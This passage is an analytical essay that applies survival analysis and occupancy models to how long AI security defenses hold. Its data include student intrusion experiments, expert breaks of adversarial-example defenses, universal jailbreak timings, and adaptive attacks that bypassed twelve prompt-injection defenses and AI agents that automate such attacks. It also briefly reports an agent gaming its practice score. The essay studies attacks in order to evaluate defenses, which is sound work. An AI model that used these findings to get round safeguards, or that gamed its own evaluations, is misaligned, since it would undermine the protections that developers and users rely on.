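Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey wildlife. If a volunteer visits a pond and hears no toads, there may be no toads, or the toads may have been quiet that evening. As with a × p, one visit to each pond lets ecologists estimate only the product ψ × d, where ψ is the share of ponds that have toads and d is the chance of hearing them on a visit if they are there.

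Repeat visits let us estimate separately the share of ponds with toads, ψ, and the chance of hearing toads on one visit to such a pond, d. Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice each. They hear toads on both visits at 18 ponds, on one visit at 24, and on neither at 58. The expected share of ponds with two detections is ψd², and the expected share with one is 2ψd(1 − d). Setting these equal to 0.18 and 0.24 gives d = 0.6 and ψ = 0.5. So there are toads at about 50 ponds, although volunteers heard them at only 42.

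MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, turned this reasoning into a general method, now called an occupancy model. For a site where five visits found nothing, the probability of that record is

ψ(1 − d)<sup>5</sup> + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers a site where the species was present and every visit missed it, and the second covers a site where it was absent. MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to American toads at 29 wetlands in Maryland, which volunteers had visited an average of about nine times each. The volunteers heard toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that toads were present at 49%.

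The same model applies to defenses if each defense is a site, a flaw that an attacker could exploit is the species, and each competent attack is a visit. Five failed attacks are then evidence of strength, and how much they count depends on how often attacks find flaws that do exist. For a defense that nobody has attacked, the exponent is zero and the formula becomes ψ + (1 − ψ), which is 1 whatever ψ is. So the neglected defense correctly has no effect on the estimate, whereas in a Kaplan–Meier curve it pushes the estimate up every month.

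Existing records of attacks contain far less than the method needs. It uses ecologists' records of visits on which they heard nothing, but researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Most defenses have also been attacked too few times. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, two visits per site gave reasonable results only if each visit had at least a 50% chance of detecting a species that was present. They advise caution when the chance of detection is below 15%, there are fewer than seven visits, and the estimated share of occupied sites is close to 100%. In that situation the model can barely distinguish an empty site from one where visitors have missed the species. An analyst who applied it to defenses could conclude that nearly all of them are flawed simply because attackers had made a few weak attempts.

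The basic model also assumes that nobody reports a species that isn't there. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011) extends it to allow for false sightings. The equivalent for defenses is a reported break in which the attacker exceeded the threat model or rebuilt the defense incorrectly.

Some flaws may be so hard to find that today's attackers would miss them on every attempt. The basic model assumes that the chance of detection is the same at every site, so it would classify a defense with such a flaw as probably sound. Ecologists can make a similar mistake with an animal that never calls when people are near. They can sometimes correct the mistake by returning with a different method, such as a trap or a camera. The equivalent for defenses is to try a new kind of attack, because the old kinds may all be unable to reveal a flaw.

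## Measuring survival in attack effort instead of calendar time

An occupancy model counts visits, so an afternoon's attack and a month's attack each count once. Another approach is to measure survival by the attacker's effort instead of time. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed this in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* after comparing security with reliability engineering, where engineers choose a clock that tracks the stress on a system. For software, engineers often count only the hours a program runs. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they may count the occasions when the reactor needs it, because a year without emergencies is no evidence that the system works. A computer system that nobody attacks can likewise run indefinitely without a breach, so Littlewood and colleagues concluded that time is rarely the right measure for deliberate attacks.

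If E is the effort it takes to break a defense, the survival function becomes

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the defense withstands more than e units of effort. The hazard becomes the rate of breaks per unit of effort. In the earlier formula, hazard = a × p, a table of dates gives only the product. Recording effort supplies a, so an analyst can estimate p, the part that depends on how breakable a defense is.

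People who rely on a defense still want to know how many months it will last. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this also requires a model of how effort builds up over time. Suppose each expert hour has a 1% chance of breaking a certain defense. If outsiders spend five hours a year on it, it has a 95% chance of lasting a year. If a company puts the same defense into a popular product and outsiders spend 100 hours a year on it, the chance drops to 37%.

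### Timing student attackers

Littlewood and three others soon tried to measure effort in practice. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) let final-year students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attack 22 workstations and a shared server while other people used them as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and had to report the time and resources they spent on each attack. Over seven weeks, 13 of them filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of these in the first few days. Nine students took control of a workstation by the same well-known method, and seven went on to control the server.

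The students' reports were too poor to give a usable measure of effort. Some students included planning time, while others counted only time spent working directly on the system. Many left out how long their programs had run. Several worked on more than one attack at once and found it hard to divide their time between them.

Chalmers later used a similar exercise for teaching and research. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes an undergraduate project that lasted about four weeks and took 40 to 80 hours. The students began with no special knowledge of security and listed every successful intrusion with the effort it took.

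*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and seldom succeed. They then use standard methods and succeed much more often. Finally, they have to invent new methods, and successes become rare again. In the second phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which means the hazard was constant.

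Littlewood and colleagues had given reasons to expect the hazard to change. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make the hazard fall as they use those ideas up. They also learn from their failures, which would make it rise. The two effects might roughly cancel out, which would fit the student data.

The students' average time per breach is less certain. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, cite Jonsson's experiments as showing that two nonprofessional attackers working together needed about four hours. McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether this was the team's total or the time each member spent, so the total effort could have been four hours or eight. They used eight in their model, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

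Published defenses may not have a constant hazard. An expert might finish the standard phase within a day. If the defense is still unbroken, its hazard per hour may then drop simply because the expert has run out of known methods.

### Expert hours

The best-documented expert attack on a defense is Carlini's break of the honeypot defense, which the security conference CCS had accepted in 2020. The break took two and a half hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* calls this "not an atypical amount of time" and reports that the attacks on the thirteen defenses in Carlini's paper with Tramèr took about as long.

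*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) gives a timeline of the break. The defense's inventors had reported a detection score of at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Minutes into the recording | Result |
|---|---|
| 44 | Carlini's basic attack matches the inventors' results |
| 72 | Detection score falls to 0.40, the first break |
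| 116 | Score falls to 0.25 |
| 142 | Score falls to 0.017 |

The defense therefore lasted 72 minutes if we stop counting when detection becomes worse than guessing, or 142 minutes if we stop at the final result. Both figures exclude any time Carlini spent reading the paper before opening the code.

They also apply only to the version that Carlini attacked. The inventors responded by adding more randomness and layers, and Carlini did not test the revised version. If a repaired version counts as a new defense, the version CCS published began with zero hours of outside attack.

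Two and a half hours may be typical of successful attacks, but it is not an estimate of how long defenses hold, because it excludes the hours attackers spend on defenses they fail to break. The same right truncation occurs when survival is measured in months.

Hours of attack effort can also show differences between defenses that have all failed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading AI models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* collects the results. The institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, they needed minutes for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, an increase of roughly 40 times. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*,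 Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

The testers got past the safeguards of every system, so a table of breaks would have the same entry for all of them and miss the large improvement visible in the hours. If the testers also became more skilled in those six months, the safeguards improved even more than the figures suggest.

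But one number may not be enough for a whole model. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards and found that a model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance to jailbreaks. An entry of "five hours" would badly mislead a company worried about one of the less protected subjects.

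### Number of attempts

Attempts are easier to record than hours because a computer can count them without relying on anyone's memory. Topol measured lifetimes in attempts, which works well when every attempt is alike. Engineers similarly judge a reactor's protection system by its chance of failing each time it is needed.

Most attacks do not consist of equal attempts. In the 1993 experiment, some students ran a program that guessed about 10,000 passwords per second. It could make 73,000 guesses in seven or eight seconds, which is about the number of commands the system logged from all the attackers in seven weeks. A count of attempts would consist almost entirely of that program's guesses, however much thought the students put into everything else.

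The chance of success can also change from one attempt to the next. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list without repeating any. With 1,000 possibilities, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance. After 900 failures, the next has a 1 in 100 chance. But when an attacker keeps trying small variations on an idea that cannot work, each failure makes the next variation look less likely to succeed. Nine hundred failed attempts can therefore mean that a defense is close to breaking or that the attacker has tested only one idea.

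### Computing cost

One run of the password program took about 24 hours on 22 workstations, or about 530 hours of machine time, and found seven passwords. The student didn't have to work for most of that time. Measuring such an attack in expert hours would greatly understate the resources it used, so some researchers measure computing time instead.

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, apply survival analysis to the time an attacking program runs before it succeeds. A lifetime ends when the network misclassifies an altered image. They fit models of how this time depends on factors such as the number of layers in the network, the defense, and how much the attacker may change the image. The fitted model gives an expected survival time, E[T], which they compare with the time it took to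 train the network, divided by the number of training images:

C = t<sub>train</sub> / E[T]

If C is above 1, attacking an image takes less time than training on one did, and they consider the network broken.

Meyers and colleagues tested versions of ResNet, a widely used family of image networks, with up to 152 layers. They added simple defenses, such as putting noise in the training images or having the network refuse to answer when it is unsure. Networks with more layers survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to process each image. Meyers and colleagues concluded that ResNet is "hopelessly insecure" even against very simple attacks by someone with full access to the network.

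Their finding about layers shows that computing time is a flawed measure, since a network can survive longer just by being slow. The ratio C has a different flaw, because it changes with training speed even when the network is no harder to attack. Suppose training takes ten hours for 50,000 images, or 0.72 seconds per image, and an attack takes 0.1 seconds. C is then 7.2, so the network counts as broken. If training the same network becomes ten times faster, C falls to 0.72 and the network passes.

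Computing time also leaves out the work of designing an attack. Meyers and colleagues used attacks from a public software library. Existing attacks had not defeated the honeypot defense, so running them for longer might have made it look very durable. An expert broke it by adapting a standard method in an afternoon. A useful record of an adaptive attack would include both the expert's hours and the computing time.

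### Two defenses after three years

In the invented cohort of ten, two defenses were still unbroken when last seen at 36 months. Outsiders had attacked only one. Suppose it had withstood 400 hours of expert attack. A calendar table lists both defenses as right-censored at 36 months, but a table of attack effort lists the attacked one as right-censored at 400 hours and the other at zero.

Surviving 400 hours of expert attack is much stronger evidence for a defense than going unattacked. If flawed defenses take 100 expert hours to break on average, with a constant hazard, a flawed defense has only about a 2% chance of lasting 400 hours, but it is certain to remain unbroken if nobody attacks it.

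The Kaplan–Meier method works with hours of attack effort as well as with months. Suppose the four broken defenses in the cohort fell after 2, 5, 12 and 30 expert hours, and the only other defense that was attacked withstood 40.

| Expert hours at break | Unbroken and under attack just before | Share that got past | Kaplan–Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
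| 12 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.33 |

The median survival time is 12 expert hours of attack, and about a third of such defenses would withstand more than 30. The four defenses that nobody attacked no longer raise the estimate, because they contribute no attack hours. The estimate still describes only the kinds of defenses that attackers choose, so measuring effort does not remove attention bias.

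One heavily attacked defense can also dominate the results. The six attacked defenses received 489 hours in total and four broke, so assuming a constant hazard would give a mean of about 122 hours. Without the defense that withstood 400 hours, the mean would be about 22. A constant hazard describes this cohort poorly, and a single average would hide the difference between one very durable defense and several weak ones.

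### What a logged hour is worth

Hours of attack effort are hard to add together when the attackers differ in skill. McQueen and colleagues asked an expert to judge how many of 20 known software flaws attackers at each skill level could exploit. The answer was 3 for a novice, 11 for an intermediate attacker and all 20 for an expert. When no known flaw works and an attacker has to wait for a new one, their formula gives an average of about 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice. They acknowledge that they have not validated some of the model's assumptions, but it is hard to doubt that experts need less time than novices.

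No rate for converting novice hours into expert hours would solve this. If only an expert could exploit a defense's one flaw, novices could work on it forever without success. Even experienced researchers can get different results from the same approach. The honeypot defense's inventors had tried the same basic attack that gave Carlini the first break, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

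Attackers also decide when to stop, and Littlewood and colleagues expect them to abandon a line of attack once its possibilities seem exhausted. If attackers give up soonest on the defenses that look strongest, those defenses will have few recorded hours of attack. The censoring is then informative, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate in hours will be too low. Attackers can also stop early because they succeeded. Some of the Swedish students quit once they controlled the server, apparently disappointed that it had been so easy.

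How attackers divide the hours also matters. One person working full time for ten weeks puts in 400 hours, the same total as 100 people who each give up after four hours. The simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues consider treats these as equivalent because it counts only total effort. They doubt that this is reasonable, since different attackers may choose from the same small set of ideas. The 100 people might all try the standard methods and stop, leaving the defense untested against any attack that takes a week to develop.

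Most of these hours are never recorded. Before the 2020 recording, Carlini usually wrote a short paper about a break and moved on. Hours spent on failed attacks are even less likely to become public. The Swedish students' reports suggest that asking attackers afterward would produce only rough figures.

Attackers also get more done per hour as tools improve. An expert can now have AI agents write and run attacks, so work that took 400 hours in 2020 might take far fewer today. Attack research has no index for converting old hours to current ones, as economists have for adjusting prices for inflation. Computing time is easier to adjust if the researchers name their hardware, as Meyers and colleagues did, because an analyst can estimate how long the same computation would take on current machines.

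## What happened when whole groups of defenses were attacked

Attackers usually choose one defense at a time, and the defenses they skip age untested. In a few projects, however, researchers have attacked a whole group. The break rate in such a group is the nearest thing to an experiment on neglected defenses, because many of those defenses might never have attracted an attacker on their own. How well this rate applies to other defenses depends mostly on how the researchers chose the group.

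### Two early groups

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from the first seven papers that proposed ways to detect adversarial examples. This was nearly a complete set, and choosing papers by date left little room to favor famous or weak methods.

The attacks evaded all ten detectors. Five detectors made the network no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who did know about it succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. Someone who counts a detector as broken only if it adds no protection would record five breaks instead of ten.

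Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and did not rely on a mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly. The two they did not break both train a network on adversarial examples, so it might be fairer to count them as one idea.

Athalye and colleagues left out three other defenses accepted at the same conference. Two came with proofs, and the third claimed only to stop attackers who lack access to the network's internals. Depending on how many of these three would have held, between 7 and 10 of the 12 defenses were breakable, or 58% to 83%. That range is narrower than any that could be given for most of the literature, because the researchers tested nearly all of the accepted defenses.

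Both results concern image defenses from an earlier period, when few inventors tested their work against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost none did in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses and got past all of them using only well-known techniques, even though better testing should have made the defenses harder to break. Most were no more robust than a baseline network.

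They reported on every defense they had initially selected, whatever the result. This matters because an attacker who tried twenty defenses and published only the thirteen successes would also appear to have a perfect record.

Suppose a share h of defenses like these would hold. If someone picks thirteen at random, the chance that all of them break is

(1 − h)<sup>13</sup>

With h at 25%, the chance that all thirteen break is only 2.4%, so a share that high is hard to believe. The usual 95% upper limit is about 21%, the value of h that makes this chance 5%. Thirteen breaks in thirteen random picks would therefore be good evidence that at most about a fifth of such defenses hold. They would not rule out a share of one in ten, because all thirteen picks would then break about a quarter of the time.

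However, the thirteen defenses were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues kept to one conference defense per idea, which required judging in advance which defenses would fail alike, so they had some notion of the flaws before they attacked. The list also left out plain adversarial training, the approach that had withstood attack in 2018. The 21% limit therefore applies at best to new ideas that these attackers found interesting.

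The limit is probably too low even for those defenses, because some of the thirteen failed in similar ways. If the thirteen count as only six independent cases, the limit rises to 39%.

### An automatic sweep

In March 2020, Croce and Hein reported a much larger test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without adjustment for each defense. They ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences, and compared each model's accuracy under attack with the figure its inventors had reported. They separately tested the models that use randomness, because those models' answers to the same image can vary.

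| Accuracy under AutoAttack | Models without randomness (49 tests) | Models with randomness (9 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than reported | 48 | 9 |
| More than 10 points lower | 13 | 7 |
| More than 30 points lower | 8 | 2 |

The break rate in this group could be 98%, 34% or 17%, depending on which row counts as a break. The first row is surely too strict, because a drop of two or three points means that the inventors' own test was slightly too weak, and the defense may still be useful. At the other extreme, four models fell below 1%, including one whose inventors had reported 64%.

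This sweep is probably a better guide than the thirteen to the ordinary conference paper on image defenses of that period, because it covers more papers and there is no sign that Croce and Hein looked for defenses with visible flaws. But they could only test defenses with a working model, and several inventors did not reply to their requests or could not supply a model or even code. The strongest models were mostly variations on adversarial training, so their good results are not separate successes.

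AutoAttack was less effective than an expert's attacks. At least three of the thirteen defenses in Tramèr and colleagues' project also appear in the sweep, and the team noted that AutoAttack had overestimated the accuracy of several models.

### Twelve language model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve language model defenses they had selected, with a success rate above 90% against most of them.

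| How the defense works | Defenses | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens messages with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
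| Runs a check that attackers are not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the tasks its inventors had used. They also allowed themselves a great deal of computing power. They wanted to find out whether each defense could fail, and did not try to measure how much work that took. Their results therefore give a date for each of the twelve breaks but no reliable count of the hours spent on it.

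The same calculation as for the thirteen gives a limit for each group that experts attacked.

| Group | Broken at least partly | Largest share that could hold, if the group were a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors, 2017 | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| ICLR 2018 | 7 of 9 | 55% |
| Image defenses, 2020 | 13 of 13 | 21% |
| Language model defenses, 2025 | 12 of 12 | 22% |

The rows shouldn't be added together into a single figure of 42 breaks in 44 attempts, because they cover different kinds of defense, which researchers chose in different ways. Nicholas Carlini also took part in all four projects, so the break rates partly measure what one unusually experienced attacker and a changing group of colleagues could do. An average researcher might have broken fewer defenses.

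The twelve defenses all rely on a language model or another trained network to resist or recognize an attack, so they also leave out an important kind of defense. Progent, for example, uses fixed rules for an agent's actions instead. In its inventors' own tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and Narisetty and colleagues later found a rate in the same range. They call the contrast with the twelve "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems right for one attack on one system.

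*AutoDojo* provides a second test of both kinds. Its automated attack had little effect on Progent or on another defense called ROPE. But on one of the paper's two sets of tasks, Progent blocked nearly all of the agents' ordinary work. The two models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of their tasks without a defense, and less than 7% with Progent. Progent did not have this problem on the other set of tasks, and ROPE did not have it on either. An agent that does almost nothing is easy to protect, so ROPE's result is more impressive.

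The same attack also did surprisingly badly against two filters that Nasr and colleagues had beaten. With GPT-4o-mini as the protected model, it raised the success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 8.2% to 19.1% against Protect AI, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% and over 90%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and models differed and Nasr and colleagues' search program had access to each filter's confidence score. Still, someone who had read only *AutoDojo* might have recorded both filters as "attacked and held", eight months after a stronger attack had beaten them.

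### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they attacked. AI agents have since begun to automate them. In the March 2025 version of AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues reported that their best agent broke 11 of 51 real defense implementations, or 21%. An attack counted as successful if it cut the network's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

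The scores rose quickly. In the version published that July, Carlini and colleagues found that an agent using Claude Opus 4, a newer model, broke 30% of the real defenses, and an ensemble of agents broke 37%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

The benchmark also includes 24 defenses from the literature that had been rewritten as student exercises, with short and tidy code. The ensemble broke 87% of these. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, close to Opus 4's 79%, but only 13% of the real implementations. Carlini and colleagues attribute this gap to messy research code, though some of it may come from differences in strength, since the exercises and the real implementations are different defenses.

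Some of the benchmark's defenses already had published breaks, so these percentages are not rates of new discoveries. The published breaks probably did not help the agents much. When the researchers gave an agent the earlier attack paper, its success rate did not improve significantly.

The price of an attempt may matter more than the success rate, because an attacker with agents no longer has to decide which defenses are interesting enough to try. Attempts on all 1,652 candidate papers from the benchmark's search would cost about $6,200 at $3.74 each, the highest price in the March version, if every paper had code that ran. An expert who spent two and a half hours on each paper would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

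Agents have also started to design general attack methods. In *Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026, researchers gave agents a library of over 30 existing methods for attacking language models, along with the results of each. Largely without human help, the agents then wrote and tested new methods, and produced some that outperformed everything in the library.

One of their targets was an openly available filter from OpenAI. The researchers tested the methods on 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not practiced on. The best existing method got past the filter 48% of the time. Methods from two separate runs of the agents got past it 75% and 80% of the time.

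The agents also attacked a large version of Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defenses from October 2025. Their best methods succeeded every time, while the best existing method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated models for a different task. All the attacks need full access to the target model's internals, so they are not a direct threat to a chatbot whose owner keeps its model private.

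*Claudini* includes a comparison that helps separate effort from skill. An ordinary tuning program adjusted the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each, but could not invent anything new. On a practice task where a lower score is better, it improved the strongest existing method from 4.02 to 2.45. The best agents reached about 0.25. Extra effort on old methods therefore explains a good part of the improvement, but more than half of it required something the tuning program lacked.

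The agents mostly found better combinations of published ideas, which apparently nobody had put together before. The researchers found few new ideas in the agents' attacks, and an agent that started without the library did far worse. A defense tested against every published method in 2025 could therefore still have been weak against a new combination of those methods.

Automated attacks can also add false breaks to the record. Late in one run, an agent began improving its practice score in ways that did not help on new targets. The researchers caught this because they had held out some targets. Anyone who enters thousands of automated breaks in a survival table will need a similar check.

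### Old ciphers and old software

People have recently used AI on other collections of old targets. One is Satoshi Tomokiyo's online list of unsolved historical ciphers. In October 2026, AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that, according to Tomokiyo, people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. An engineer, Carter Church, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

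Until then, a survival table would have listed that letter as right-censored at 217 years, which readers could easily have taken as a sign that the cipher was extremely strong. Six hours is so little work that neglect seems a better explanation. Perhaps few capable people had ever spent a day on it.

In 2026, AI systems also found flaws that had been in software for decades. A flaw's age is not evidence that it was hard to find, because millions of people may have run the program without searching it for weaknesses. Similarly, many people may download a defense without attacking it.

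Neither case proves neglect, because the new attackers were also more capable than the old ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks as a step change from earlier leading models. A target that such a model breaks may have been neglected, or it may have withstood every capable person who attacked it before.

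Two invented collections of ciphers illustrate the problem. The hazard is again the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Collection | Attempts per cipher per year | Chance each succeeds | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and neglected, before AI | 0.01 | 50% | 0.005 |
| Hard and well studied, before AI | 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Either one, with AI | 20 | 50% | 10 |

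Before AI, people solve about one cipher in 200 each year in both collections. Once AI arrives, about 57% of each collection is solved within a month. The easy ciphers are solved only because somebody tries them, and the hard ones mostly because of new skill. The solution dates follow the same pattern in both collections, so even a sudden wave of breaks does not show whether a collection was easy or hard.

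The real list probably contained both kinds. A public list of unsolved ciphers encourages people to try them, and some had presumably resisted serious attempts. Others may have looked too dull or too short to bother with.

Ciphers are also a poor basis for predictions about defenses. Somebody wrote each message to be read, so a solution normally exists, even if too little text survives for anyone to find it, whereas a defense may have no flaw that an attacker within its threat model could use. Even if most ciphers on a list have been solved, it doesn't follow that most old defenses would be broken too.

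Lists of old software flaws that AI found leave out the programs AI searched without finding anything, so they have the same right truncation as a table of broken defenses. In one test that included unsuccessful searches, the AI company Anthropic used two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, to attack simulated copies of 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The models found two new flaws, fewer than one per thousand contracts.

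Smart contracts may be unusually well tested, since anyone who breaks one can steal the money in it. The search was also shallow, as GPT-5's share cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The other 2,847 contracts have held against an attack of that size by 2025 models, which is only slightly better than no test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every neglected target is weak.

### Why older survival times no longer predict later ones

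A Kaplan–Meier curve groups lifetimes by age, so it can predict future lifetimes only if a three-year-old defense today faces about the same risk as a three-year-old defense did in the past. That was never quite true, because attack methods kept improving, and automated attacks that take little effort to run have made it much less true.

Suppose neglected image defenses with working code had been breaking at 5% a year. If someone ran the July 2025 ensemble against all of them, and they resembled those in the benchmark, about 37% would break in a single pass, even though they were as strong as the day before. At the old rate, that many breaks would have taken nine years.

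Such a sweep would also distort recorded lifetimes, as the batch of thirteen did in 2020, but on a larger scale, because defenses from 2016 and 2024 could be broken on the same day.

The higher hazard may not last. After an agent has tried every defense, the unbroken ones are mostly those it cannot break, so running it again the next week would add few breaks. The hazard would then stay low until a stronger model came out. If attacks proceed this way, the risk to a defense depends more on when AI models are released than on the defense's age, and an estimate from a period with few breaks will be too low.

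New defenses, however, could last longer than old ones did, because their inventors can run the same agents before publishing. *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum test for any new defense. If inventors do this, they will seldom publish defenses that current agents can break. Something similar probably happened with AutoAttack, which became a standard test for image defenses after 2020. Predictions based on lifetimes from before 2025 may therefore be too long for old, untested defenses and too short for new ones that have passed an automated attack.

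An analyst can partly solve the problem by splitting each defense's record at a calendar date. In an invented example, a group of defenses has 20 breaks in 400 years of combined observation before 2025, or 5% a year, and 40 breaks in 80 years from 2025 on, or 50% a year. Combining the two periods gives 12.5% a year, which is wrong for both. The separate rates show that something changed in 2025, but not how much of the change came from new attention and how much from new skill.

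## How much a long unbroken record should raise confidence

Survival curves and break rates describe groups of defenses, but anyone deciding whether to use a defense has to judge that particular one. Here, a defense is strong if no attack within its threat model can break it, and weak otherwise. Learning that nobody has publicly broken a defense should raise our confidence that it is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

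Let s be the probability that the defense is strong before we look at its record, and let u be the chance that a weak defense would still be unbroken today. Strong defenses never break, so

P(strong | unbroken) = s / (s + (1 − s) × u)

If u is 1, the result is s, and we have learned nothing from the record. As u falls toward 0, the result rises toward 1. A long record is therefore evidence of strength only to the extent that attackers would have publicly broken a weak defense by now. Age affects the result only by lowering u.

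### Three unbroken defenses

In an invented set of 1,000 defenses, 100 are strong and 900 are weak, so s is 10%. That figure is not absurdly low, because the experts who broke all thirteen of their targets in 2020 could easily have done so if one such defense in ten were strong.

Suppose first that each defense has a 20% chance of having been attacked, and that an attack on a weak one succeeds 90% of the time. Attackers then break 18% of the 900 weak defenses, or 162, and 738 remain. Of the 838 unbroken defenses, 100 are strong, or about 12%.

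If the chance of an attack is 95% instead, only about 130 weak defenses remain unbroken, and the figure rises to 43%. About 45 of these were never attacked, and the attacks on the other 85 failed.

Now suppose we know that five attackers have independently tried each defense, each with a 50% chance of breaking a weak one. Each attempt halves the number of weak defenses still unbroken, from 900 to 450 after the first and to about 28 after the fifth.

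| What we know about the attacks | Weak defenses still unbroken | Chance that an unbroken defense is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of an attack that works 90% of the time | 738 of 900 | 12% |
| 95% chance of an attack that works 90% of the time | 130 of 900 | 43% |
| Five independent attempts that each work 50% of the time | 28 of 900 | 78% |

All three defenses could be the same age.

The result also depends on the starting probability that the defense is strong. Five such attempts multiply the odds of strength by 32, which raises a 50% probability to 97%, but a 1% probability to only 24%. People who disagree about how common strong defenses are will still disagree after seeing the same record.

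Age alone raises confidence slowly. Suppose the 20% is the chance of one attack in each three-year period. An unbroken defense then has a 12% chance of being strong after three years and 17% after nine, and it takes about 33 years to reach 50%. These figures assume that attackers stay interested. If they lose interest after three years, the chance stays at 12% however long the defense goes unbroken.

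### When attackers share methods

The 78% depends on the five attempts being independent, so that each one breaks half of the weak defenses that survived the others. This is rarely quite true, because attackers read the same papers and download the same software.

In the extreme case, all five run the same program in the same way. A weak defense that withstands the program once will withstand it five times, so 450 weak defenses remain and the chance that a surviving defense is strong is only 18%. If one of the five had used an unrelated method, also with a 50% chance of breaking a weak defense, the chance would be 31%.

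Even partial overlap between attempts makes a long record much weaker evidence of strength. Suppose the usual methods find the flaws in half of the weak defenses 90% of the time, and those in the other half only 10% of the time. A single attempt on a weak defense still succeeds 50% of the time on average. But after five failed attempts, about 266 weak defenses remain, nearly all with flaws that the usual methods rarely find, and the chance that a surviving defense is strong is 27%. After twenty such attempts the chance is 65%, which is still lower than after five independent attempts.

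A defense can withstand one attack and fail under another, so AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, includes different methods. Croce and Hein found one image defense that kept 89% accuracy under one of the four and 0% under another. Someone with only the first attack could have run it for years without finding the flaw.

Failed attacks can also be too weak to give much evidence that a defense is strong. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, which describes a contest between attacks and defended networks, notes that most attacks fail because of trivial side effects. For example, a defense may hide the information that an attack uses to choose its next step, without making the network any harder to fool. If each of five independent attempts has only a 10% chance of breaking a weak defense, surviving all five raises the probability that the defense is strong from 10% to just 16%.

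### Reading silence

We often know how old a defense is but very little about who has attacked it. Two reasonable arguments still support trusting an old defense.

Prominence is a rough proxy for exposure to attack. If researchers have cited a defense a thousand times and compared their own methods with it for years, someone is much more likely to have seriously tried to break it than a defense nobody mentions, so it is closer to the 43% case than to the 12% case. I think this is a good argument for trusting prominent defenses, but it gives little reason to trust an obscure defense more as it gets older.

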